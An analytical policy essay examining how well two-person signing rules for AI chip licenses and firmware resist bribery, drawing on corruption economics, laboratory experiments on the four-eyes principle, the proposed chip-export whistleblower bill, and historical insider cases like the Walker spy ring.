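If a two-person rule only doubled the number of bribes, it would hardly deter a rich buyer. At April 2026 rents, a year of computing on the buyer's 10,000 halted accelerators was worth about $400 million. Paying one insider $20 million would leave the buyer $380 million, and paying a second the same amount would leave $360 million. Each insider would have to demand about $200 million before the bribes alone made the deal unprofitable.

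But either signer can also block the deal or report it. The power to block raises the price somewhat, but the risk of a report matters far more, as long as the two signers decide independently and the buyer can't choose who they are.

### Signers who can each block the deal

*Corruption* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) analyzes officials who sell complementary permits, meaning that a business needs all of them. A single boss who controls every permit keeps the price of each one moderate, because a high price for one reduces sales of the others. Officials who set their own prices ignore this effect, since the lost bribes would have gone to colleagues. The total price therefore rises, fewer businesses pay it, and the officials together collect less than the boss would have. The paper contrasts the Soviet Union, where the Communist Party kept officials in line, with Russia after communism, where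 an investor might have to bribe several agencies separately.

Suppose many buyers want an unauthorized signature, and its value to them is spread evenly between zero and $400 million. Each signer sets a bribe b to maximize b × (1 − T/400), where T is the total of all the bribes in millions. The best choice is b = 400 − T, so with n independent signers the total comes to 400 × n/(n + 1). Ignoring the signers' own risks, this gives:

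| Independent signers | Bribe to each | Total bribe | Share of buyers who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 million | $200 million | 50% |
| 2 | $133 million | $267 million | 33% |
| 3 | $100 million | $300 million | 25% |
| 10 | $36 million | $364 million | 9% |

A second signer raises the total bribe by a third here, but only if the two set their prices separately. If they set a price together, they will charge $200 million in total, the same as a single signer.

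The model fits a single secret deal less well than it fits an office that sells permits to anyone. With a single buyer whose $400 million everyone knows about, the buyer and the two signers would have to bargain. If each signer needed at least $20 million and the three split the remaining $360 million equally, each signer would get $140 million and the buyer would keep $120 million. With one signer, the buyer would keep $190 million.

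However, signers may not know how much their signatures are worth, and in most known cases insiders settled for a small share of the value. We therefore use a bribe of $20 million below and assume that neither signer holds out for more.

### The chance that someone reports the offer

Let s be the chance that a person approached accepts the bribe and doesn't report it. V is the unlocking value, B is the bribe to each insider, and C is what exposure would cost the buyer. If the buyer pays only after delivery and the two insiders decide independently, approaching them is worthwhile when:

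s²(V − 2B) > (1 − s²)C

The left side is the chance that both accept, multiplied by what the buyer would keep. The right side is the chance that at least one does not, multiplied by the cost of exposure. With a single signer, the condition is s(V − B) > (1 − s)C.

With V = $400 million, B = $20 million and s = 0.1, approaching one signer is worthwhile if exposure would cost the buyer less than about $42 million. Approaching two is worthwhile only if exposure would cost less than about $3.6 million. The limit falls by a factor of nearly 12, mostly because the chance of success drops from one in ten to one in a hundred. The extra $20 million in bribes accounts for very little of the fall.

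| Chance that each person accepts (s) | One signer is worth approaching if C is below | Two signers are worth approaching if C is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $20 million | $0.9 million |
| 0.1 | $42 million | $3.6 million |
| 0.3 | $163 million | $36 million |
| 0.5 | $380 million | $120 million |

Nobody knows s for people who sign chip licenses or firmware, and a buyer can raise it by offering more. If doubling each bribe to $40 million doubled s to 0.2, the two-signer limit would rise from $3.6 million to about $13 million. A rich buyer would therefore probably offer well above an insider's minimum. A larger offer wouldn't work on people who would report a bribe of any size.

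The condition counts every failed attempt as an exposure, which overstates the buyer's risk because some people will refuse and say nothing. If 10% accept, 30% report the offer and 60% quietly refuse, the limit becomes about $127 million for one signer and $11 million for two, so the second signer still cuts it by a factor of nearly 12.

For a company, C might include criminal charges, US sanctions and the loss of foreign customers and suppliers. If C were $100 million, approaching two signers would be worthwhile only if s, each signer's chance of accepting, were at least 47%. A state that shields its agents has much less to lose. Its agents may have diplomatic immunity or work from a country that won't extradite them, and no US court can make their government pay a meaningful fine. Exposure might lead to little more than an expelled officer and a diplomatic quarrel. If C were only $1 million,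 approaching two signers would be worthwhile whenever s was above about 5%.

Even a well-protected state would lose the chance to try again soon, because the regulator would investigate and might replace its keys. But a two-person rule clearly deters companies more than it deters states.

### When the signers trust each other

Multiplying s by itself assumes that the second person's answer is independent of the first's. That may be wrong if the first insider helps to recruit the second, as happened at AT&T. A colleague of ten years is less alarming than a stranger with a large offer, knows who is short of money, and can judge how to raise the subject.

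Suppose the first insider still has a 10% chance of accepting, but a trusted colleague then accepts 80% of the time. The chance of getting both signatures rises from 1% to 8%, and the limit on C rises from $3.6 million to about $31 million, not far below the $42 million limit for a single signer.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, final version 1986) explains why such alliances are hard to stop from inside an organization. In its three-level model, a supervisor observes something about an agent's work and reports it to a principal, who can't see the agent's effort.

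If the principal can see every payment, it can get the truth simply by paying the supervisor the same salary whatever the report says, so that the supervisor has nothing to gain by lying. But if the agent can secretly reward the supervisor, the two will choose the report that brings them the most money in total and share it. Tirole gives the example of an engineer who samples a factory worker's output for faulty pieces. When the engineer can hide faults and the principal sees only that pieces arrive, the engineer's reports are worthless, and the principal would do better not to hire an engineer.

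The second signer at a regulator is in much the same position as the engineer. A signer on a fixed salary has no financial reason to approve a false request unless a colleague offers a share of the bribe. Tirole expects most such hidden rewards to be something other than money. A signer who approves a friend's requests without checking them, in return for the same treatment, may receive no money and may not even know about the bribe.

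As evidence, Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen mostly sided with their workers and that managers struggled to get reliable information from them. *A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies* (2010) argues that Tirole's 1986 paper contains an error, but readers can follow the factory example without the formal model.

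Side deals do the principal no harm in one case, when the outcome can be measured in money and the supervisor doesn't mind risk. The principal can then take a fixed income and leave the supervisor with all the gains and losses. A license signer on those terms would have to pay for the damage from every wrongful signature, which no employee could afford.

Tirole also argues that long working relationships help alliances form, which may explain why organizations use outside consultants and why some governments rotate civil servants. He expects organizations to rely on impersonal rules for the same reason. A regulator could use software that blocks the signing of a license for any chip inspectors have reported missing, however well the two signers get on.

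### Two fixed signers or any two from a pool

Requiring two particular people to sign is safer than accepting any two from a larger group, if the buyer can choose whom to approach. Suppose one signer in 20 would take a given bribe. The chance that both members of a fixed pair would take it is 0.25%. If any two of three signers are enough, the chance that the group contains at least two willing people is about 0.7%. That chance rises to nearly 9% with ten signers and about 72% with 50.

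The buyer still has to find two willing signers, and the difficulty depends on whether the others report the offer. If everyone who refuses also reports it, the first wrong choice ends the attempt and a larger pool doesn't help a buyer who picks at random, but if many people refuse quietly, the buyer can keep trying. With the earlier figures of 10% accepting, 30% reporting and 60% quietly refusing, the chance of reaching two willing signers before anyone reports is about 6% in a pool of ten, compared with 1% for a fixed pair. A buyer who knew which signers had debts or grievances would do better.

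A pool also makes it harder for each signer to hold out for a larger bribe. Shleifer and Vishny find that bribes fall when officials compete to sell the same permit. If any two of ten signatures are enough, a signer who demands $140 million loses the bribe to a colleague who would accept $20 million. The price should fall toward the minimum acceptable bribe, which is above zero because each signer still has to be compensated for the risk of prison.

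A fixed pair has its own weakness, because two people who sign together every day are likely to become friends. The regulator could avoid both problems by drawing two signers at random from a pool for each request. If two people in a pool of ten were corrupt, they would be drawn together only once in 45 requests on average, and every other request would have at least one signer with no part in the scheme. This is harder for small offices, where people go on vacation and only a few may be qualified to check a firmware image.

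### Deals that no court will enforce

Whoever acts first, the insider by signing or the buyer by paying, has to trust the other. If the first signer insists on payment in advance, the buyer may lose the money when the second signer refuses. In the numerical example, paying the first signer $20 million on acceptance would lower the two-signer limit on C from $3.6 million to about $1.8 million.

It also gives the second signer more bargaining power. Once the buyer has spent the first $20 million, that money no longer affects the decision. The first signature is useless without the second, so the buyer would rationally pay the second signer up to the full $400 million.

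Distrust should be a bigger obstacle to buying firmware than to buying licenses. A round of sample licenses for 10,000 B300s was worth about $7.6 million at the April rent, so the two sides could trade one round at a time and stop if either cheated. The insider delivers firmware only once, and afterward has nothing left to withhold if the buyer doesn't pay.

A government can try to make this distrust worse. Lambsdorff, in *Deterrence and Constrained Enforcement*, describes two ways to limit corruption without relying on trustworthy officials. One is to deter it with high penalties and a high risk of detection, perhaps with leniency for those who report themselves. The other is to make corrupt deals hard to enforce by keeping the probability of detection low and letting offenders keep their gains. An official who takes money upfront could then cheat the briber at little risk, because the punishment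 would be mild.

A chip regulator could hardly adopt all of the second approach, because one undetected firmware signature might unlock 100,000 accelerators, but it could use part of it. *Fighting Corruption with Asymmetric Penalties and Leniency* recommends punishing officials less for taking a bribe and more for doing what the briber paid for. An insider who took $20 million, signed nothing and reported the bribe to the regulator might even be allowed to keep the money. Buyers would then be very reluctant to pay in advance.

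### Immunity and leniency

The best-known proposal for turning the payer and the taker of a bribe against each other came from Kaushik Basu, then chief economic adviser to India's finance ministry. Basu (2011), in *Why, for a Class of Bribes, the Act of Giving a Bribe*, considered harassment bribes, which people pay to get something they are already entitled to, such as a tax refund. He proposed making it legal to pay such a bribe, doubling the official's fine and returning the bribe to the payer. Payers could then profit by exposing the official once they had received what they were owed, and officials who foresaw this would stop asking for bribes.

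A bribe for an unauthorized signature gets the buyer something it has no right to, so it is not a harassment bribe. Basu rejects full immunity for the briber in such cases, although he still leans toward punishing the official more heavily. He also warns that people who bribe regularly have a reputation to protect and may not want to expose anyone. A buyer who needed new licenses every six days would be in that position.

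Immunity for the buyer could even strengthen the deal, because if only the insider faced prison, the buyer could threaten to report an insider who took the money and didn't sign. *Symmetric vs. Asymmetric Punishment Regimes for Collusive Bribery* supports this concern with an experiment in Bonn and Shanghai, in which officials were less likely to grant the favor when both sides faced the same punishment. Even for harassment bribes, Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues found in *Letting the briber go free* that retaliation by officials could weaken the benefits of immunity.

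China, Russia and Japan treat the briber more leniently than the official, while the United States criminalizes both giving and taking a bribe. India has moved away from Basu's proposal. Spontaneous Order reports that an amendment to the country's corruption law made giving a bribe a direct offense and ended the existing immunity.

Leniency for the first insider to confess looks more promising than immunity for the buyer. If both signers are corrupt, each has to worry that the other will confess first. The United States and the European Union already use conditional leniency against price-fixing cartels, according to *Asymmetric Punishment as an Instrument of Corruption Control*, but asymmetric punishment is rare for bribery.

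The worry that the other signer will confess raises the price of the bribe. Suppose an Nvidia engineer with $13.5 million to lose faces a 50% chance of punishment when acting alone. If there is also a 30% chance that the other signer will confess, the total chance of punishment rises to 65%. By the formula used earlier, the engineer's minimum acceptable bribe rises from $13.5 million to about $25 million. If the signers are old friends, they might put the chance of betrayal near zero, and the price would hardly change.

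Immunity from prosecution may not be enough to make anyone confess. An engineer who has already taken $20 million and sees a 50% chance of punishment can expect to come out about $3.3 million ahead by staying quiet. Confessing would avoid prison and fines, but the engineer would lose the bribe, the job and, by the earlier estimate, $7.5 million in pay and unvested stock. Confessing would make financial sense only if the engineer thought the chance of punishment was above 82%.

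If the first person to confess could keep the bribe, that threshold would drop to about 22%. But this would reward people for selling a signature and then turning in their partner, so it would be safer to make the offer only to those who had not yet signed.

### Rewards for reporting an offer

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report violations of US export controls. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced it in April 2025. A House committee approved a companion bill in April 2026 (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025), and the Senate unanimously passed its version in May (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). The legislation was pending in the House in June (whistleblower.law, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026)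 and doesn't appear to have become law since.

The whistleblower bill also doesn't seem to be one of the three measures that lawmakers want in the defense bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) covers that effort and lists the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act among its subjects, but not the whistleblower bill.

Under the Senate text, reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), a whistleblower could receive 10% to 30% of the fine the government collects. The bill also covers attempts and conspiracies, so an insider could in principle earn an award by reporting an offer before anyone signed anything. Foreigners are eligible, and people can report anonymously, although they may have to identify themselves to be paid. An employee fired for reporting could get the job back with double back pay.

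*Issue Brief*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that the chipmaker TSMC may face a $1 billion fine for making AI chips that reached Huawei through front companies, and 30% of that would be $300 million. Such fines are very rare. The brief puts annual penalties for export violations since fiscal 2011 at between $2.4 million and over $1 billion, with a median of $29 million.

| Fine collected | Award at 10% | Award at 30% |
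|---|---|---|
| $2.4 million (lowest annual total) | $240,000 | $720,000 |
| $29 million (median annual total) | $2.9 million | $8.7 million |
| $200 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| $1 billion (possible TSMC fine) | $100 million | $300 million |

An award can be smaller than the bribe and still make reporting the better choice, because taking a bribe is risky and reporting one is legal. The engineer who expects to gain $3.3 million from a $20 million bribe would do better to report it if the award were worth more than $3.3 million. That would require a collected fine of about $11 million at the 30% award rate or $33 million at the 10% rate. Matching the full $20 million would require a fine of $67 million to $200 million.

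The biggest weakness is that the award depends on the government collecting the fine. IAPS acknowledges that companies without a US presence are hard to penalize and that small resellers may be unable to pay, but replies that many of the companies involved are large and have US assets or business. That is a fair answer for server makers and distributors. But a foreign intelligence service would pay no fine, so reporting it would earn no award, even though a two-person rule does least to deter this kind of buyer.

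An insider might still collect an award by helping investigators find the distributor that originally diverted the chips. A request for 10,000 licenses would have to identify 10,000 chips, which investigators could trace back to that distributor. At US prices, that many B300s cost at least $625 million. Civil fines can reach twice the value of a transaction, so an award of $100 million or more is possible in theory.

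Some details of the Senate text are poorly suited to insiders who sign licenses. It excludes federal employees acting within the scope of their duties, which might rule out a signer who was offered a bribe at work. It also generally disqualifies information that a person got by breaking the criminal law, so an insider who had already joined the scheme might get nothing for confessing. There are exceptions, such as when reporting was necessary to prevent serious financial harm. The bill mentions forfeited property when it sets up the program, but the award is a share of the fine, so a person who reported a $20 million bribe would apparently earn nothing from its seizure.

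The government would also have up to 60 days to decide whether a report was credible. That may be acceptable for investigating past shipments, but it is far too long when somebody is about to sign a firmware image. The insider would need a faster way to reach whoever controls the key.

Critics of earlier whistleblower programs worried that employees would exaggerate or bypass their employer's reporting channels. To discourage exaggeration, the bill requires claimants to swear to their information and lets the government ban people who repeatedly file reports that aren't credible. As for bypassing employers, IAPS notes that three-quarters of those who reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission in fiscal 2021 had tried internal channels first. The commission's program, the model for the bill, has helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over the past decade.

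Another objection is that people might stage violations to claim the reward. IAPS considers this highly unlikely because awards come only from penalties a wrongdoer has paid. An insider could still encourage a buyer to offer a bribe and then report it, but a buyer worried about this would be less likely to approach anyone.

IAPS also recommends limiting the fund to awards and the program's core costs. It warns that the Bureau of Industry and Security would have a reason to seek unjust penalties if it could spend the money on enforcement in general. The Senate text allows wider enforcement spending once all outstanding awards have been paid.

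The case for rewards is that outsiders rarely see these violations in time. Lawfare points out that the TSMC case was discovered only when a research firm examined a Huawei chip, after millions of chips had gone to China. An unauthorized firmware signature would probably be even harder for outsiders to spot.

A fixed payment might work better than a share of a fine for insiders who sign licenses. A regulator could pay, say, $1 million for any report of a genuine bribe offer, even if the buyer is never caught, and make its own officials eligible. If this cut each signer's chance of accepting a bribe from 10% to 5%, the limit on C would fall by about half with one signer, from $42 million to $20 million, and by three-quarters with two independent signers, from $3.6 million to $900,000.

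## What laboratory experiments show about bribing two people

In a 2011 laboratory experiment in Munich, bribes succeeded 25% of the time when one official decided alone and 47% of the time when two officials had to agree. If the two had decided independently, each with a 25% chance of agreeing, about 6% of bribes would have succeeded.

Later experiments have given mixed results, which seem to depend largely on whether the two officials can talk in private. Nobody in these experiments risked prison, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often real signers would take a bribe. They are more useful for designing a two-person rule.

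### The Munich experiment

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) had 192 participants play a bribery game for ten rounds. In each round, a briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, worth 5 euro cents each. The experimenter tripled the bribe, on the assumption that money means more to a poor official than to a wealthy client. The official could reject the bribe or accept it. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favor or do nothing in return.

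The favor earned the briber 16 units (80 cents), cost the official 4 units and cost the public 24. The public's loss fell on four other participants in some sessions and came out of a donation to Doctors Without Borders in others. A purely selfish official would keep the bribe and skip the favor, so a briber who expected this would offer nothing. The briber therefore has to trust the official to some extent, as a chip buyer would have to trust an insider.

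In half the sessions, two officials made each decision together. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange typed messages for one minute. If they never agreed, the honest choice prevailed, so either official could block the deal.

| Who decided | What each official received | Average bribe (units) | Deals that succeeded |
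|---|---|---|---|
| One official, one briber | The full tripled bribe | 3.18 | 25% |
| One official, alternating between two bribers | The full tripled bribe | 3.16 | 25% |
| Two officials, one briber | The full tripled bribe each | 3.58 | 47% |
| Two officials, two bribers | Half of the tripled bribe | 4.15 | 42% |

The third row isolates the effect of deciding together, because each official had the same money at stake as an official acting alone. The fourth row is closer to a real bribe, which the two officials would have to share. Splitting the money reduced corruption slightly, even though bribers offered more to compensate. The pairs were still much more corrupt than single officials.

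### Why two officials were easier to bribe

More than half of the gap between 6% and 47% came from officials who changed their minds. In the version with full bribes, both officials initially favored the corrupt deal in about 24% of rounds and disagreed in another 32%. Although either official could veto the deal, 73% of the disagreements ended in a corrupt deal, compared with 53% when the officials had to split the bribe.

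The rest of the gap existed before the two officials discussed that round's bribe. On average, each official in a pair initially favored corruption about 40% of the time. If they had chosen independently, both would have favored it in 16% of rounds, so their choices were already linked. They had seen the same bribes and shared the same history with the briber, and conversations in earlier rounds may have made both of them more willing.

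Of 132 statements in the chat records, 56% included an argument for keeping up a profitable relationship with the briber. In some of these, participants proposed refusing a small bribe so that the briber would send more next time. Only 12% of the statements mentioned the harm to others. When someone raised a moral objection, a message about profit followed more than three-quarters of the time, and 82% of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal.

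Schikora concludes that discussion helped pairs see how much they could earn over ten rounds by cooperating with the briber. A single official was more likely than a pair to take the money and do nothing, which discouraged further bribes.

Pairs also responded more sharply than single officials to the size of the bribe. Schikora estimated that a 2-unit bribe had a 15% chance of success with one official and 9% with two, while a 10-unit bribe had a 72% chance with one and 92% with two. This should worry a regulator facing a buyer who can offer tens of millions of dollars.

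But the argument that persuaded most pairs depends on there being a next round. It therefore applies much more to chip licenses than to limit-removing firmware, which an insider would sign only once.

### Whether the two officials can talk

*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015) also found that groups were more corrupt than individuals, among both bribers and officials and in both China and Germany. The exception was German women, who were less corrupt in groups than alone. The study's dataset (Li, Bühren and Frank, *Converted data*, 2015) covers 504 students at universities in the two countries.

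Other experiments give more support to the two-person rule. *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?* (Fan, Ying and colleagues, 2019) found that the rule significantly reduced corruption by making the outcome of a bribe less certain. But the benefit disappeared when the experiment included an intermediary who knew the lowest bribe the official would accept. In the chip case, a former colleague of the signers might know this.

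In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put the two people on the briber's side. This reduced bribes when participants played repeatedly, but not when they played once. The result is more relevant to how a company controls its own payments than to how a regulator organizes its signers.

The groups that became more corrupt in the Munich and China–Germany experiments could talk before deciding, while Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's bribers could not. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, tested whether this explained the difference. The 177 participants played five rounds, each time in a new random group. A firm could offer a fixed bribe to two officials, and the deal went ahead only if both accepted. Some pairs of officials could chat for 30 seconds first.

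| | No discussion | 30-second chat |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who accepted, counted individually | 50% | 52% |
| Both accepted | 25% | 41% |
| Both refused | 25% | 38% |
| One accepted and one refused | 50% | 21% |

Without discussion, half of the individuals accepted the bribe and both members accepted in 25% of pairs, exactly as expected if each person decided independently. Chatting hardly changed how many individuals accepted, but it helped pairs settle on the same answer. Most messages were short attempts to agree, and few mentioned honesty or harm.

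In the earlier example with $20 million bribes and a 50% chance of acceptance, adding a second signer cut the exposure cost a buyer could tolerate from $380 million to $120 million. With Horten's 41% rate for pairs who could chat, the limit would be about $250 million. Private discussion would therefore remove about half the benefit of adding a second signer.

Horten's experiment is weak evidence on its own. It was run for a student's seminar paper, participants received snacks instead of money, and the harm to society was a torn-up blank sheet of paper. It also had no version with a single official. Firms offered bribes less often when officials could chat, so the share of all possible deals that went through rose only from 17% to 22%. That difference could easily be chance.

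Sharing a decision may also make people feel less responsible for it. In *Easier Together*, Verbel (2024) found that participants were 9 percentage points more likely to accept a bribe than to embezzle money alone, although both acts had the same consequences for everyone. But someone who takes a bribe already shares responsibility with the briber, so it is unclear how much difference a second official would make.

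### Pairs who never speak to each other

Preventing discussion may not be enough, because people can also signal through their actions. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had pairs of participants roll dice in private. The first player reported a number. The second saw that report, then rolled and reported a number too. If the two numbers matched, each player earned that number in euros.

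Over 20 rounds, the pairs reported matches 81.5% of the time, compared with 55% for people who played both roles alone and 16.7% expected from honest players. The players in pairs could not chat, but they could signal to each other through the numbers they reported. In five of the 20 pairs, the first player reported a six in every round, and all five second players reported a match every time. Only a third of the other second players always reported a match. In one pair, the second player answered a four with a six, apparently to suggest that they both report higher numbers.

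A signer who sees that a colleague has already approved a suspicious request might read the approval as an invitation in the same way. A regulator could avoid this by hiding each signer's decision until both have decided.

Paying the second player a fixed €1 per round cut matches to about 42%, still far above the honest rate. These second players were lying purely for their partner's benefit, so a fixed salary may not be enough to stop a signer from doing a colleague a favor.

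In the dice game, neither player could cheat the other. Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues allowed cheating in an experiment with 378 students (*Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma*, 2024). The second player could report one less than the first player's number and take both players' earnings. Students who knew little about each other's past behavior often betrayed their partners. Collaboration worked better when everyone could see what the others in their group had reported. Participants in that version chose to take part 94% of the time, compared with 82% to 84% in the other versions.

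Corrupt signers would have a similar problem, because people willing to cheat an employer may also cheat an accomplice. In the experiment, those who had been dishonest on their own were more likely to betray a partner. Members of a small team that has worked together for years know each other well enough to reduce that risk, but signers from separate offices would know much less about each other.

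### Rotating the officials

The evidence for staff rotation is stronger. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) compared bribers who faced the same official for 30 rounds with bribers who faced a randomly chosen official each round. Rotation cut the average bribe by 44% and the share of rounds that ended in a corrupt decision from 43.3% to 14.3%.

This was partly because bribers could no longer reward a helpful official in the next round. Officials who did receive bribes were also less likely to return the favor. A chip buyer who needed new licenses every six days would face the same problem if a different signer handled each request.

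Later studies mostly agree, although they differ on how bribers respond. Bühren, in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that rotation made officials less corrupt in both countries, but only German bribers cut back significantly. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, found that firms offered bribes just as often under rotation, but officials accepted fewer.

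These experiments separated the briber from the official, but they did not test what happens when two officials who must agree keep changing partners. The closest evidence is in *Improving Truthful Reporting of Polluting Firms by Rotating Inspectors* (Shen, Betz and colleagues, 2020). In its game, a firm that under-reported its pollution had to get past a verifier and then a government official, and both could be corrupt. Changing all the partners made firms and verifiers more honest, but partial rotation did not. No form of rotation had a significant effect on the officials.

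A regulator that rotated one signer and left the other in place might therefore gain little. Rotation also requires training more people and leaves each with less experience. These drawbacks would be greater for checking firmware than for approving routine license requests.

### How real signers would differ

The paired officials in Schikora's and Horten's experiments could not report each other to the authorities, which is the biggest difference from real signers. An honest official in Munich could only refuse, and the other official could keep arguing for the bribe at no risk. A real signer who suggested taking a bribe would be giving a colleague evidence of a crime, and perhaps a chance at a reward. In the earlier calculations, a second signer deterred buyers mainly because of the risk of being reported, which neither experiment included.

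Real signers also risk prison. Players in the Munich game risked no punishment beyond the small fixed cost of the favor. In Abbink's game, each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose everything they had earned. In an earlier version of that game, even this risk significantly reduced corruption. A real chance of several years in prison should have a much larger effect.

Some experiments found more corruption when the stakes were higher. In Munich, pairs were most corrupt when the bribes were largest. Weisel and Shalvi found no change when they doubled the payoffs, but *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Leib, Köbis and colleagues covering 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people, found more joint dishonesty when the financial incentives were high. The sums in these experiments were far smaller than a $20 million bribe, with participants in Munich earning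 about €14 on average, but the results give no reason to expect pairs to become more honest as the sums grow.

The same meta-analysis found less joint dishonesty in field studies than in laboratories, and less when it harmed other people. Both findings suggest that real signers would be somewhat more honest than the laboratory participants. But the harm from an unauthorized chip license would be remote and hard to picture. Leib also reports that dishonesty spreads within groups, and suggests forgiving people who come forward about their own part.

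Neutral instructions probably matter less than one might expect. The Munich participants never read the word "bribe", whereas a signer would know what the money was for. But Schikora cites an earlier study in which describing the game as corruption made no significant difference to how people played.

The Munich experiment resembled a real office in keeping the same partners together, but the partners were anonymous. People who know each other well find it easier to bring up an offer and harder to refuse one, though they may also be ashamed to suggest a crime to someone they see every day. The first effect is probably stronger for two people who have worked together for years, which would make them easier to bribe than two strangers in a laboratory.

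Rotation has the best support of the possible safeguards. The evidence for preventing private discussion is weaker and comes mainly from Horten's small experiment and the contrast between earlier studies. Random pairing has hardly any direct support, and it may do little by itself, because Horten's participants met new partners every round and 30 seconds of chat still made them agree more often.

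The three measures should work better together. A regulator could draw two signers at random for each request and keep their names from each other and from the buyer until both had decided. In an office of ten, a corrupt signer could still ask around to find the other, but every colleague who heard the question could report it.

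## How two-person rules have held up in practice

In two well-known thefts that got past a two-person rule, nobody is known to have bribed the second person. In one, the second person was out of the room, and in the other, robbers had taken both key holders' families hostage. Many other insiders never had to get past a second person, including the most damaging seller of cryptographic keys in US history.

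### The Walker spy ring

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold the Soviet Union the keys used to encrypt the Navy's messages. In the abstract of her 2001 thesis, Major Laura Heath asks why the Fleet Broadcasting System was "so completely defenseless against one rogue sailor, acting alone" (reproduced in Schneier on Security's *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*).

Walker sold key material from at least 1967 until he retired in 1976, according to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*. By then he had found a replacement. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Radioman's Sentence for Espionage Is Upheld* reports that after about six years of spying he recruited Jerry Whitworth, a longtime friend and fellow radioman who later supervised cryptographic equipment and material. He also recruited his brother Arthur and his son Michael.

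Walker made about $4,000 a month from spying on top of his Navy salary, according to Station HYPO. Whitworth received $332,000 through Walker, which would be worth over $1 million today. *United States of America v. Jerry Alfred Whitworth* (Boochever, 1988) dates the alleged sales to between 1975 and 1984, so Whitworth made around $35,000 a year. A Soviet defector said the keys had let Moscow read more than a million American messages.

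After Walker left the Navy, he paid Whitworth for continued access to the keys. He was not buying a second approval, because either man could take the keys alone. The ring therefore shows what can happen without a two-person rule, and how easily one insider can recruit friends and family.

Walker's ex-wife knew about the spying, and he had once forged a clearance to keep investigators from interviewing her. She eventually talked to the FBI, which opened a full investigation in March 1985. ClearanceJobs' *Codename Wind Flyer* (2022) reports that agents interviewed her and the couple's daughter again, gave both polygraph tests, and arrested Walker that May. He got life in prison and Whitworth got 365 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy's Long Sentence Upheld*. A corrupt chip-license signer would probably face a far shorter sentence than either.

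The Navy first responded by cutting the number of people with access to classified material and introducing random briefcase checks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage*. It also imposed two-person control on cryptographic material. A veteran who dealt with the aftermath recalled in a comment at Schneier on Security (2005) that everyone belonged to one of two groups and that the rule became "a scheduling nightmare."

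Two-person control would have made Walker's early spying much harder. He was good at recruiting, but his recruits were people he had known for years, and the Navy decided who served beside him. We don't know whether the rule has stopped anyone since. It is also very hard to schedule, which gives busy people a reason not to follow it fully.

### Absent, threatened or not looking

The McDonald's Monopoly fraud exploited a small lapse in a two-person rule. Jerome Jacobson, who ran security for the marketing company behind the promotion, carried the most valuable winning game pieces to the packaging plants in sealed envelopes. An independent auditor traveled with him so that he would never be alone with them. But the auditor was a woman, so Jacobson swapped the pieces in airport men's rooms. His accomplices paid him for the pieces and posed as winners. By the time the FBI arrested him in 2001,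 he had diverted prizes worth more than $20 million. The auditor apparently didn't know about the scheme and received none of the money.

The envelopes had seals meant to reveal tampering, but he had obtained spares. Such seals are weak protection in any case. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a study of 120 types of tamper-evident seal in which researchers defeated every type in ways the usual inspections did not detect. The equivalent weakness in a licensing office would be a file that someone could change after the second person had checked it, so the second signature should cover the exact file that goes to the chip.

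At the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, two managers had to work together to open the vault. In 2004 robbers held both managers' families hostage and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. If the acquittal was right, the two-person rule meant that the robbers had to take a second family hostage, but they didn't have to bribe anyone. Higher pay and rewards for reporting would then have made little difference to either manager.

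Sometimes a required second check isn't carried out. In the mid-2000s, Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute where anyone leaving the vault had to pass through two radiation detectors, one American and one less sensitive Russian model. On Thursdays, the building next door released enough radiation to set off the American detector, so the staff switched it off, and every insider knew which day would be best for a theft. Nobody is known to have stolen anything there, but an insider could just as easily plan around a second signer who approves everything on a busy Thursday.

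Insiders do conspire, though not always for money. In 1984, two of Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards conspired to kill her after she ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists. One was a longtime guard and a personal favorite of hers, and the other was new. In 1998, insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Conspiracies made up about 10% of the insider crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, nobody rated a conspiracy of several insiders as highly credible.

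| Case | What happened to the second check | Known bribe to the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Walker ring | Nobody else had to approve | None needed |
| McDonald's Monopoly | The auditor was out of the room | None |
| Northern Bank | Robbers threatened both managers' families | None |
| Russian institute | Staff switched off one detector | None (no known theft) |
| Gandhi's bodyguards | Both guards apparently had the same grievance | None |

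These five cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they can't show how often each kind of failure occurs. In other frauds, one approver surely did pay another. But the five cases do show that the price of a second bribe is the wrong measure of a two-person rule's strength if there is an easier way to get past the second person.

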